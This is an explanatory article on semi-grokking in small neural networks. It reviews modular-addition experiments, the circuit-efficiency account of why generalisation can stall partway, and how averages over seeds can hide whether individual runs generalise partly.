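# Partial generalisation after prolonged training in neural networks, and its explanations

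## What is partial generalisation after prolonged training?

Partial generalisation after prolonged training, or semi-grokking, occurs in some small neural networks. The network first learns to answer all of its training examples correctly but fails on unseen examples. After thousands or even millions of further training steps with little visible progress, it starts to answer unseen examples correctly too, but only some of them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, having predicted the outcome before they looked for it. In grokking, the complete form, the late improvement continues to near-perfect accuracy.

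A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers in small steps so that the network's outputs move towards the right answers on a set of examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples that the network answers correctly. Test accuracy, which many papers call validation accuracy, is the same measure on examples kept out of training. A network generalises to the extent that it does better than guessing on these held-out examples.

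### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI first described the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about order or size and had to work out the structure from the filled entries. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, with half of all equations in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The term "grokking" comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand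 it completely.

Power and colleagues also found that, within a range of training-set sizes, training on less data increased the time needed to reach 100% accuracy but didn't lower the final accuracy, as it normally would. On one permutation task, with 25–30% of the data in the training set, removing a further 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. In this pattern, a shortage of data only delays generalisation, so a late rise in accuracy that stops halfway needs a separate explanation.

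Researchers define grokking differently. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) describes a steep, delayed rise from 0% to "a fixed value" and notes that harder tasks do not always reach 100% afterwards, so his usage includes some partial cases. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, requiring 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy, and measures the delay between reaching the two. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers tend to treat grokking as a matter of degree, and consider a curve more grokking-like when the gap is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect and the jump is more abrupt. The same paper notes that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed, which is why nearly all the evidence comes from small artificial tasks.

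### Modular addition and the three outcomes

The standard task is modular addition: given a and b, predict the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, p is 12, and five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Most semi-grokking experiments use p = 113, so a and b each run from 0 to 112. That gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to test a network on every pair it has not trained on.

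There are 113 possible answers, so random guessing is right about 0.9% of the time. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on 30% of the pairs, roughly 3,830, and tested on the other 8,940 or so. Guessing would get about 79 of the test pairs right, while a network with 50% test accuracy gets nearly 4,500, too many to be explained by luck.

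The table sketches the learning curve for each of three outcomes, in idealised figures for a task with about a hundred possible answers.

| Curve | Start of training | Training set just fitted | Long plateau | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy, all three outcomes | about 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy, no generalisation | about 1% | near chance | near chance | near chance |
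| Test accuracy, partial generalisation | about 1% | near chance | near chance | middling, say 50–85% |
| Test accuracy, full generalisation | about 1% | near chance | near chance | close to 100% |

Experiments have produced runs with almost no generalisation, partial generalisation and near-complete generalisation. The networks of Power and colleagues failed to generalise on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even with 95% of all equations in the training set, and Gromov, using a simpler type of network, never saw test accuracy on it rise above 1%. Varma and colleagues show a modular-addition run that ends at 83% test accuracy. In the main setup of Nanda and colleagues, test accuracy climbed to near 100% after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

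### Why training still changes a network that makes no mistakes

Training can still change a network that already answers every training example correctly, because the quantity it minimises can still fall. For each input, the network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. Accuracy therefore depends only on which logit is highest. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the training examples. This loss depends on how far the correct answer's logit is above the others.

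Take three possible answers with logits 2, 0 and 0, where the first is correct. The network puts a probability of about 79% on it, and the loss is 0.24. Now double all the logits to 4, 0 and 0. The prediction is the same, but the probability rises to 96% and the loss drops to 0.04. Varma and colleagues prove the general version. For one example the loss equals

log(1 + Σ exp(wrong logit − correct logit)),

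where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. When the network is right, every difference inside the sum is negative. Multiplying all logits by a number above 1 makes each difference more negative, so the loss falls. It never reaches zero, and there is always something to gain from larger logits.

Larger logits usually require larger weights, and here a second force comes in. The weight norm is the overall size of the network's parameters, the square root of the sum of their squares. Many experimenters add a penalty called weight decay, which pushes this norm down. In the setup of Varma and colleagues, training minimises

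cross-entropy + α × ½ × (weight norm)²,

with α setting the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy favours bigger logits and weight decay favours smaller weights, and training can settle only where the two balance. Until then the weights keep moving, even at 100% training accuracy. In particular, the total falls if the network switches to a mechanism that produces the same logits from smaller weights, a property that Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

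This account does not cover every case. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularisation (any method that discourages needlessly complicated solutions). But the million-step run of Power and colleagues had no weight decay, and Gromov's networks grok under plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. The training loss also doesn't have to fall by much. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), which also deals with modular addition, describes a setting where test accuracy goes from zero to 100% while the training cross-entropy stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss of a network that spreads its probability evenly over all p answers. The correct logit is only slightly ahead on every training pair, but the network's internal features still improve.

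### Circuits and the trigonometric algorithm

A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that maps inputs to logits. For modular addition, researchers distinguish a memorising circuit, which stores the training answers, from a generalising circuit, which computes the rule. Both fit the training data, and one network can contain both at once. Varma and colleagues say they do not understand how the memorising circuit works. Researchers understand the generalising circuit much better because Nanda and colleagues analysed a trained one-layer transformer and found that it adds numbers using rotations around a circle.

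The method uses a few key frequencies. Each frequency is a whole number k that sets an angle w = 2πk/p for each unit of the input. For each key frequency, the network takes the following steps.

1. The first layer turns a into the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), which fix a point on a circle at angle wa. It does the same for b.
2. The middle layers combine these by the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is the point at angle w(a+b), so the two angles have been added. Since p units make a whole number of turns, the division by p takes care of itself.
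3. The last layers compute cos(w(a+b−c)) for every candidate answer c. This equals 1 when c is the correct remainder and is smaller for every other candidate.
4. The network adds up these cosines over all its key frequencies, and the sum is the logit for c.

A small case with p = 7 shows the steps at work. Let a = 3 and b = 6, so that the sum is 9 and the correct remainder is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. Together they make 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, and 102.9° is where 2 sits. At frequency 2 each unit is worth twice the angle. The cosines for the seven candidates are:

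| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum (the logit) | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the correct answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, come close. Adding frequency 2, which gives those neighbours low scores, increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Combining frequencies matters far more with p = 113, because at any single frequency the best wrong answer has a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

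Nanda and colleagues' main network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) out of a possible 56. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits clearly increased the loss, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, which is strong evidence that the network works this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) surveys earlier work and reports that one-layer transformers use three to eight frequencies in this algorithm, also called "Clock", but that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms.

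Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circuit's growth. The network memorised its training data in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until about epoch 9,400, the trigonometric circuit formed while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss improved suddenly only afterwards, as the memorised component shrank. For most of the plateau, then, test accuracy was a poor measure of what the network had learned. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes a similar point with a simple model that can be solved mathematically. The weight on the useful feature can approach its ideal value while leftover contributions from irrelevant features delay a given test accuracy, or prevent the model from ever reaching it.

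### Three readings of a middling score

A reported test accuracy of, say, 60% can describe quite different situations.

A test accuracy of 60% may describe a single network that gets 60% of the unseen examples right. Semi-grokking in the strict sense is a claim about single networks, so supporting it means showing individual runs. Varma and colleagues plot the test accuracy of each run as a separate line, and the 83% accuracy they report comes from one network.

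The figure may also be an average over several runs. Experimenters usually repeat a run with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the initial weights. If two out of three runs generalise fully and the other stays at chance, the mean is 67%, although no network scores close to that. Power and colleagues, for instance, plot the best accuracy within 100,000 steps against the share of data in the training set, averaged over three seeds. A point halfway up such a curve could mean that every run generalised partially, or that some generalised fully and the others failed completely. Measuring each seed separately avoids this problem. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures the delay this way, with ten seeds for each model size.

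Finally, the same network may succeed fully on one kind of input and fail on another. Gromov gives an example for the task (n + m)² modulo p, using weights he wrote by hand. The weights rely on a square root of each possible answer, but modulo an odd prime p every non-zero square has two roots. With p = 7, both 3² and 4² leave remainder 2. Weights built around the root 3 give the right answer for pairs that add up to 3 but fail for pairs that add up to 4, and accuracy over all pairs is about 50%.

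Memorisation can produce a similar split. Varma and colleagues mention that some memorising circuits give (b, a) the same answer as (a, b). If such a network were trained on a random 30% of the pairs, about 30% of the unseen pairs would be mirror images of training pairs. The network would answer those correctly and nearly all the others wrongly. It would score around 30%, over thirty times the chance level, having learned nothing about addition except that order does not matter. Plotting each run separately would not reveal this split, because it occurs within a single run. Finding it requires sorting the test examples by type and computing the accuracy for each type.

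## In which experiments has it been seen?

Two research groups have reported semi-grokking in networks trained from random initial weights, both using modular addition with p = 113. Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained 200 networks and found at least six clear cases. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2024) reports it for a range of model and dataset sizes, though mostly as averages over seeds.

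### The 200-run sweep

Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking involves a critical dataset size, the number of training examples at which the generalising and memorising circuits are equally efficient. They expected pure memorisation well below that size and grokking well above it. Partial generalisation was possible near it, where training might keep a mixture of the two circuits and end at a middling test accuracy. But training might also settle on one circuit, so that each run would either grok or fail. The theory allowed both outcomes, so they needed an experiment to find out which occurs.

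The model was a one-layer transformer with a hidden size of 128, meaning that it represents each symbol as a list of 128 numbers. It was trained with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent with built-in weight decay, here set to 1.0, and every step used the whole training set. The experiment covered 20 dataset sizes, evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, with 10 random seeds at each size. These training sets hold only 12–16% of the 12,769 possible pairs, compared with the 30% that Nanda and colleagues used for ordinary grokking.

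At least 6 of the 200 runs (3%) showed clear semi-grokking when training ended. Varma and colleagues do not say how far from 0% or 100% a run's accuracy must be to count as clear. The count also depends on when training stopped, because many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully.

Their example of semi-grokking is the single run in which the network ended at 83%, answering around 9,000 unseen pairs correctly. A network that only gave (b, a) the stored answer for (a, b) would score about 16%, because at most 16% of the pairs were in the training set.

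Varma and colleagues give three reasons why they found the effect hard to produce:

- Training takes extremely long. The time needed to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and their estimate of the critical size was well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking.
- The critical size differs from run to run. The seed affects how efficient each circuit turns out to be, so a dataset size that balances the circuits in one run can leave them unbalanced in the next.
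- Test accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits. A slight advantage for either one is enough to push the score close to 0% or 100%.

They therefore relied on doing many runs. They chose dataset sizes slightly above their best estimate of the typical critical size and expected that, by chance, a few runs would have an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one, so that the two would be evenly matched. Because they picked this range to catch semi-grokking, the 3% figure does not estimate how common it is in general, but it does suggest that the effect is rare even in this range. They ran this experiment on modular addition only.

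Two features of the 83% run remain unexplained. Its test accuracy spiked several times before converging, and its training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range instead of settling. Varma and colleagues describe both as peculiar to semi-grokking and leave them to future work. The simple account of two balanced circuits is incomplete for this run, because a smooth approach to a stable mixture of circuits would produce neither feature.

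### Varying the size of the model

Huang and colleagues extended the experiment to models of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers with seven hidden sizes between 32 and 64 on datasets of 2,000 to 4,000 pairs, in steps of 200, and used 11 seeds for each combination, for a total of 847 runs. All the models reached perfect training accuracy within a few epochs, and larger models needed less data to generalise. At a hidden size of 64, the average test accuracy was close to perfect with 3,000 training pairs, while at 32 it took 4,000. The DeepMind networks were twice as wide as the widest of these and generalised with even less data, which fits the trend.

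A separate experiment measured how much each model could memorise. The experimenters gave all 12,769 pairs random answers, so that there was no rule to find, and recorded the share each model learned. They gave (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer because addition has that symmetry and a model can exploit it to store less. Memorisation capacity rose steadily with model size and varied little between the three seeds.

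As models grow, memorisation capacity rises and the critical dataset size falls. Plotted against model size, the two curves cross and divide the chart into four regions. Huang and colleagues associate each region with a type of training run and show one example of each.

| Regime | Size of the training set | What happens in training | Example shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Above the memorisation capacity | The model memorises part of the data, then starts to generalise, and training and test accuracy rise together | Hidden size 8, 3,000 pairs |
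| "Ungrokking" | Within capacity, below the critical size | The model memorises everything and never generalises | Hidden size 32, 2,600 pairs |
| Semi-grokking | Within capacity, close to the critical size | The model memorises everything, then generalises partly | Hidden size 32, 3,000 pairs |
| Grokking | Within capacity, above the critical size | The model memorises everything, then generalises almost fully | Hidden size 64, 3,000 pairs |

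The name "ungrokking" is confusing here, because Varma and colleagues introduced it for a network that has already grokked and then loses the ability to generalise when training continues on a smaller dataset. The models in this region of the chart never generalised, so "pure memorisation" describes them better.

The meaning of "critical dataset size" also differs between papers. Varma and colleagues define it by equal efficiency, so semi-grokking should appear around it. Huang and colleagues did not measure efficiency in their sweep. In practice, they used the accuracy curves and took the critical size to be the point where test accuracy becomes nearly perfect, so semi-grokking appears below it. For a hidden size of 64, they put the critical size at about 3,000 pairs and semi-grokking between 2,000 and 3,000.

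The chart also implies that, when the training set is small, increasingly large models should pass through progression, pure memorisation, semi-grokking and grokking in turn, so that test accuracy rises, falls and rises again. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern double descent because the test error falls twice. It appeared in a second sweep, over hidden sizes from 4 to 100. With 2,600 training pairs, models with hidden sizes from 24 to 40 had a test accuracy of zero, and both smaller and larger ones did better. With 3,000 pairs, accuracy dipped less, between hidden sizes of 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 pairs it improved steadily with size. Making the task harder, by asking for (a + b)² instead of a + b, deepened the dip at 3,000 pairs to zero, as the experimenters had predicted.

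### What an average over seeds can hide

Huang and colleagues conclude that, at every model size they tested, semi-grokking occurs over a range of dataset sizes about 1,000 training examples wide. If so, it would be an ordinary outcome that anyone could reproduce by choosing a dataset size within that range. But the plotted accuracies are means over 11 seeds, and an intermediate mean could come from a mix of runs with high and low accuracy.

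If semi-grokking never happened, each seed would have a threshold number of training examples, below which the run fails completely, at 1% test accuracy, and above which it generalises completely. With the 11 thresholds spread evenly between 2,000 and 3,000 examples, the mean test accuracies would be as follows.

| Training examples | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,600 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
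| Seeds that generalise fully | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Mean test accuracy | 1% | 19% | 37% | 64% | 82% | 100% |

The mean rises gradually over an interval of 1,000 examples, although no network in this example ever generalises partly. The interval measures how much the threshold varies between seeds. It is realistic to assume such variation, since Varma and colleagues report variation in the critical size between seeds as one of their difficulties.

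Averages close to 0% or 100% do not have this problem, because all the runs must have ended at about the same accuracy. The Tsinghua results are therefore clear at these extremes. At a hidden size of 32, for instance, all the runs failed with 2,600 pairs and nearly all succeeded with 4,000. Averages in between could come from partial successes, a mixture of complete successes and failures, or both.

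The width of the interval is also uncertain because the sweep may not have covered all of it. For a hidden size of 64, the interval starts at 2,000 examples, the smallest dataset in the sweep, so middling averages might continue below that point. Similarly, the interval for a hidden size of 32 ends at the largest dataset in the sweep and might extend beyond it.

The DeepMind sweep gives some reason to prefer the mixture. If partial generalisation were the normal result across 1,000 examples, a sweep of 550 examples close to the critical size should have produced a large share of intermediate final scores. It produced at least six in 200, and many other runs had intermediate scores for part of training. The comparison is imperfect because the networks were wider and may have trained for a different length of time. If the Tsinghua runs stopped earlier, more of them could have ended on a temporary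 plateau.

The Tsinghua paper plots a single run with a hidden size of 32 and 3,000 examples. The network reaches perfect training accuracy and then, much later, a moderate test accuracy, with several plateaus on the way. So at least one run in the interval did generalise partly, in a model a quarter as wide as the one at DeepMind. The curve doesn't show how many of the other ten seeds did the same. A list of the 11 final accuracies for each setting would show this. A rougher guide is the 95% confidence band that Huang and colleagues draw around the averages in their second sweep, which includes this setting. If six seeds score 100% and five score 1%, the mean is 55% and the band extends roughly 35 points in each direction, whereas if all 11 runs end near 55%, the band is very narrow.

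Evidence from a much smaller network also supports the mixture. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on tasks such as a·b + c·d modulo 10, with single-digit inputs, and counted a run as successful if it ever reached 70% accuracy on held-out examples. Four of ten seeds succeeded when the training set contained 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, and all ten succeeded when it contained 3,000. Ootani found "little intermediate behavior per seed" across training-set sizes. Runs stayed at chance below the threshold size and became nearly perfect above it. Averaging runs near the threshold would therefore give a middling score that few of them had.

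Some runs did reach intermediate scores, though. On the simpler task of adding two digits modulo 10, with a weight decay of 0.1, nine of ten seeds reached 70% but only seven reached 80%, so two must have peaked in between. These two runs are weak candidates for semi-grokking. The test set had only 20 pairs, of which each run got 14 or 15 right, and test accuracy in this setting closely followed training accuracy instead of rising after a long plateau. Still, they show that counting successes can hide partial generalisation just as averaging can, since a run at 75% counts as a success or a failure depending on whether the cut-off is 70% or 80%.

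The same experiments suggest caution about single runs. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. The outcome changed between success and failure for 49 of the seeds, although the total number of successes barely changed, from 74 to 81. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics card changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds. If larger networks are similarly sensitive, which nobody has tested, rerunning the seed behind a published semi-grokking curve on another machine might not reproduce the curve. Researchers would need to reproduce the share of runs that end in partial generalisation instead.

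### Progression is a different kind of partial generalisation

Some of the middling scores in the Tsinghua experiments come from models too small to memorise all their training data. A transformer with a hidden size of 8, trained on 3,000 pairs, first memorises some of the answers. Later it begins to learn the rule, and its accuracy improves on both training and test examples. Its test curve can look much like semi-grokking, with a long flat stretch followed by a rise to a middling level.

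The cause is different, because this network still gives wrong answers on its training set. If it assigns a probability of 1% to the correct answer for a training pair, that pair contributes 4.6 to the cross-entropy loss, compared with 0.01 at 99%. The network has no capacity left to memorise the pair, so it can make this improvement only by learning something that applies to many pairs at once. Fitting the training data therefore moves it towards the rule, even without a preference for small weights.

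In semi-grokking, the network already answers every training pair correctly before the late change, so errors on the training set cannot cause it. Huang and colleagues, like Varma and colleagues, attribute the partial generalisation to two circuits of similar efficiency, so training ends with a mixture of both instead of switching fully to the generalising one.

The weight norm also moves in opposite directions in progression and full grokking. In the progression runs it rises as the model begins to generalise, in one of them markedly between epochs 30,000 and 40,000, because the network is adding a new mechanism to reduce its errors, which requires larger weights. In grokking runs with a hidden size of 64 and the same number of training pairs, the norm falls as the generalising circuit takes over. Huang and colleagues do not extend this comparison to semi-grokking. A safer way to tell the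 cases apart is to check training accuracy when test accuracy starts to rise. If it is still well short of 100%, the run is a case of progression. Among five seeds at a hidden size of 8, only some showed the second rise in training accuracy that marks progression.

The boundary between progression and grokking is less clear than the four-region chart implies. The chart predicts that a model will memorise first and generalise later if it has enough capacity to memorise its data and enough data to favour the rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested models on modular division with half of all pairs in the training set, and many generalised without delay even though they had room to memorise. The paper estimates capacity at about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113 the training answers amount to some 43,000 bits, so a network of around 55,000 parameters should be able to store them,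 but delayed generalisation began only in models larger than that.

Speed predicted the onset better. The experiments measured how long each model took to memorise random answers with the same total information, and how long it took to generalise on the real task. Consistent grokking began near the model size at which memorising became faster than generalising, although typically at about two-thirds of the predicted number of parameters. A model can therefore have ample capacity and still learn the rule before it finishes memorising. This work does not look at semi-grokking, but it means that one has to look at the training curve to tell which regime a run belongs to, because the model's size relative to its dataset is not enough.

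### The missing replication

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the 200-run sweep around the critical dataset size and plot every run. Several recent grokking studies are similar in some respects, but none was designed to find semi-grokking.

Some experiments used a single training-set size, so they could not search for the balance point. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares network types and training methods on addition modulo 97, always with the same 1,882 training pairs, or 20% of the table. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) does report results for each seed, but its modular addition networks trained on 8,938 pairs, which is 70% of the table and more than four times the largest dataset in the DeepMind sweep. Under the efficiency account, we would expect full generalisation with that much data. The paper also trained image networks on data from the Ising model,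 a physicist's model of magnetism, and one of ten seeds persistently failed to grok while the others succeeded. An average over those seeds would have looked slightly incomplete, for the reason already given.

Other choices of method would hide semi-grokking runs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* calculates average generalisation times only from runs that reach 99% test accuracy in the time allowed, so a run that ended at 83% would not count. *Exploring Grokking* (2024), which varied the fraction of data, the model and the optimiser, describes grokking as a sharp transition from no generalisation to perfect generalisation.

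None of this contradicts the 2023 result. If about 3% of runs in a narrow range of dataset sizes end in semi-grokking, an experiment with three or five seeds outside that range would probably find none. But the evidence that individual networks trained from scratch can end up generalising only partially still comes mainly from the six or more runs at DeepMind and the one curve from Tsinghua.

### Late and imperfect improvement on text

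In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for a critical amount of data for training small transformers to classify text. They found some late improvements that stop well short of 100%, but it is doubtful whether these count as semi-grokking.

The main experiment used IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the network has to label as positive or negative. A one-layer transformer soon fitted its training reviews, but its test accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87%. With less training data than the critical amount, test accuracy reached only about 67%.

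Zhu and colleagues had to start training with weights ten times their usual size and keep weight decay low, at 0.01, to get a delay on film reviews. Because they engineered the delay, their result is consistent with the observation in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed.

The final score of 87% also can't be compared directly with 83% on modular addition. Modular addition has an exact rule that gives the right answer for every pair, so a network at 83% is clearly missing something it could have learned. Film reviews have no such rule, and 87% may be close to the best a one-layer network can do on them. Zhu and colleagues treat 87% as full generalisation for this task and define their critical data size relative to the model's best accuracy. The 67% result is a closer parallel, since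 it lies a little under halfway between guessing and 87%. But a network could reach 67% by learning a few words that indicate whether a review is positive or negative, without memorisation competing with a general rule, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

The same researchers also trained networks on modular addition with p = 113. With 2,000 training pairs, the network memorised its data within about 500 steps and reached 100% test accuracy at around step 3,500. Runs with 1,000 and 1,500 pairs stayed below 50%, which could reflect either failure to generalise or partial generalisation. Some DeepMind runs in this range took millions of epochs, so a shorter run could not rule out a later rise.

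Their results on model size conflict with those from Tsinghua. On film reviews, larger models needed more data to generalise well, while on modular addition Huang and colleagues found that larger models needed less. The two sets of experiments differ in task, initial weights and definition of the critical size, and no one has yet varied these one at a time. Until someone does, the dataset size at which to look for semi-grokking has to be found separately for each task and type of network.

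## How would competition between two circuits produce a middling score?

Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a change from one circuit to another. A network first fits its training data with a memorising circuit, because that circuit forms quickly. A generalising circuit forms more slowly but produces the same logits with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. On this account, a middling score comes from a shift that stops partway, with both circuits still affecting the answers. This requires training to settle on a mixture of the two circuits and the balance between them to vary from one input to another, but the explanation doesn't guarantee either condition.

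### Efficiency and the order of events

A circuit's efficiency, the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm, determines how strong it becomes. Cross-entropy loss pushes the circuit to grow stronger, while weight decay pushes it to shrink. These pressures balance at a greater strength in a more efficient circuit, because the same increase in norm raises its logits more.

According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions together are enough to produce grokking:

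1. The network can fit the training data with either of two circuits, one that memorises and fails on unseen examples, and one that generalises.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Test accuracy rises because the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, and it rises late because the generalising circuit forms more slowly. Early in training, the memorising circuit produces nearly all of the logits. As the generalising circuit forms, it can produce part of them with a smaller weight norm, so training strengthens it and weakens the memorising circuit. As expected from a change to a more efficient circuit, the sum of squared weights in the main run of Nanda and colleagues fell smoothly while the trigonometric circuit formed, then dropped sharply as the memorised component disappeared.

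The weights the two circuits need can be compared only at the same training loss. Nanda and colleagues point out that, for any solution and any strength of weight decay, there is some training loss at which the pressure to reduce the loss balances the pressure to shrink the weights. The generalising solution therefore needs only smaller weights than memorisation does at the same loss, not small weights in absolute terms. They expected networks to settle at a slightly lower training loss after generalising, and theirs did.

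It is still unclear why the generalising circuit forms more slowly, and Varma and colleagues list this as an open question. Nanda and colleagues suggest that each part of a circuit is of little use until the other parts work. If so, improving any one part barely reduces the loss at first, and progress speeds up as the circuit nears completion.

The efficiency explanation had two forerunners. Nanda and colleagues set out an informal version in an appendix and called the evidence for it only suggestive. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) modelled training as an interaction between patterns that a network learns at different speeds. The pattern learned most slowly generalises well, and the network's inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, eventually favours it. Varma and colleagues replaced this general tendency with a measurable quantity and used it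 to work out how the outcome should depend on the amount of training data.

### Why the balance depends on the size of the dataset

A network trained with weight decay on a set of examples should, on average, be at least as efficient as one trained the same way on that set plus one more example. If the second network were more efficient, it would also be the better solution for the smaller set, since it would fit those examples about equally well with smaller weights.

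If the first network already answers the extra example correctly, adding the example probably doesn't increase the loss, and training can arrive at the same network again. Otherwise, the network needs a larger weight norm to fit the example.

A generalising circuit answers new examples correctly, so its efficiency should stay the same as the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to change with nearly every new example, so its efficiency should fall. Varma and colleagues expect the memorising circuit to be more efficient when there are fewer than five training examples. This advantage shrinks as the training set grows, and at the critical dataset size the two circuits are equally efficient.

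Nanda and colleagues had made a similar argument in terms of complexity, concluding that memorising must become more complex than the rule once the training set is large enough. Varma and colleagues add that when a task has few possible inputs, even the complete set may be too small for this to happen.

Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to model size. Larger models have a smaller critical dataset size, which they attribute to memorising becoming less efficient relative to using the rule.

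The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size. Stronger weight decay penalises the norm of both circuits more heavily and may change how long grokking takes, but the same circuit still needs less norm. One result from Nanda and colleagues appears to conflict with this. They trained networks on modular addition with p = 53, using 30% of the pairs, or about 840 examples. The networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1, but they grokked with a weight decay of 5. Nanda and colleagues suspected that memorising so few pairs takes so little norm that only a stronger penalty would favour the rule. On the efficiency account, if the rule needed less norm than memorisation at a weight decay of 5, it also needed less at 1, and the networks should have generalised eventually. Longer runs with a weight decay of 1 would help to decide between these interpretations.

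### A model with two fixed circuits

Near the critical size, neither circuit is clearly more efficient, and the argument so far does not establish whether training keeps one or both. Varma and colleagues studied this with a small mathematical model that replaces each circuit with a fixed table of logits.

For every input, the generalising circuit gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to all others. The memorising circuit does the same on training inputs, but on each test input it gives the logit of 1 to a wrong answer. The network adds the two tables together:

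logits = w_G × generalising circuit + w_M × memorising circuit

Training adjusts only the two circuit weights, w_G and w_M, each of which multiplies a whole circuit. On a training input, the correct answer has a logit of w_G + w_M. On a test input, the correct answer has a logit of w_G, one wrong answer has a logit of w_M, and the rest have logits of 0.

Each circuit also has a unit norm P, the weight norm it needs when its circuit weight is 1. A lower unit norm means a more efficient circuit. At circuit weight w, the model sets the norm to

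w^(1/k) × P,

where k stands for depth. The formula comes from a simple network with k layers, no constant terms, and units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If one multiplies all the parameters of such a network by c, each layer contributes a factor of c and the outputs grow by c^k. In a three-layer network, for example, doubling the parameters makes the logits eight times as large. To multiply the logits by w, one therefore has to multiply the parameters by only w^(1/k).

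Weight decay penalises the square of the norm, so training minimises

cross-entropy + (α/2) × [(w_G^(1/k) P_G)² + (w_M^(1/k) P_M)²].

Varma and colleagues used this model to simulate grokking with 113 possible answers, k = 1.2 and α = 0.005. To control how fast each circuit grows, they made each circuit weight the product of two factors. The training signal for one factor is proportional to the size of the other, so a circuit with small initial factors grows slowly. The first factor started at 0 for both circuits, and the second started at 1 for the memorising circuit. They varied the unit norms and the starting value of the generalising circuit's second factor.

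| Unit norm, generalising | Unit norm, memorising | Second factor at the start, generalising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.005 | Grokking: the generalising circuit becomes significant only around step 2,500, then replaces the memorising one |
| 4 | 2 | 0.005 | The generalising circuit never grows, and test loss stays high |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss, without a delay |

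The simulation supports the claim that the three conditions are sufficient, because grokking appeared when all three held and disappeared when either the efficiency or the speed condition failed. Varma and colleagues do not offer the simulation as a quantitative model of real networks, which must develop their circuits during training.

### When training keeps both circuits

A theorem in the same paper, Theorem D.4, gives the best possible circuit weights. It assumes that all circuits produce identical logits on the training set. Cross-entropy then depends only on the total circuit weight, and the remaining question is how to divide that total at the lowest cost in weight decay. For ordinary weight decay, the answer depends on k:

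- If k is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes all the weight, and every less efficient circuit gets none.
- If k is below 2, every circuit gets some weight, in proportion to P^(−2k/(2−k)).

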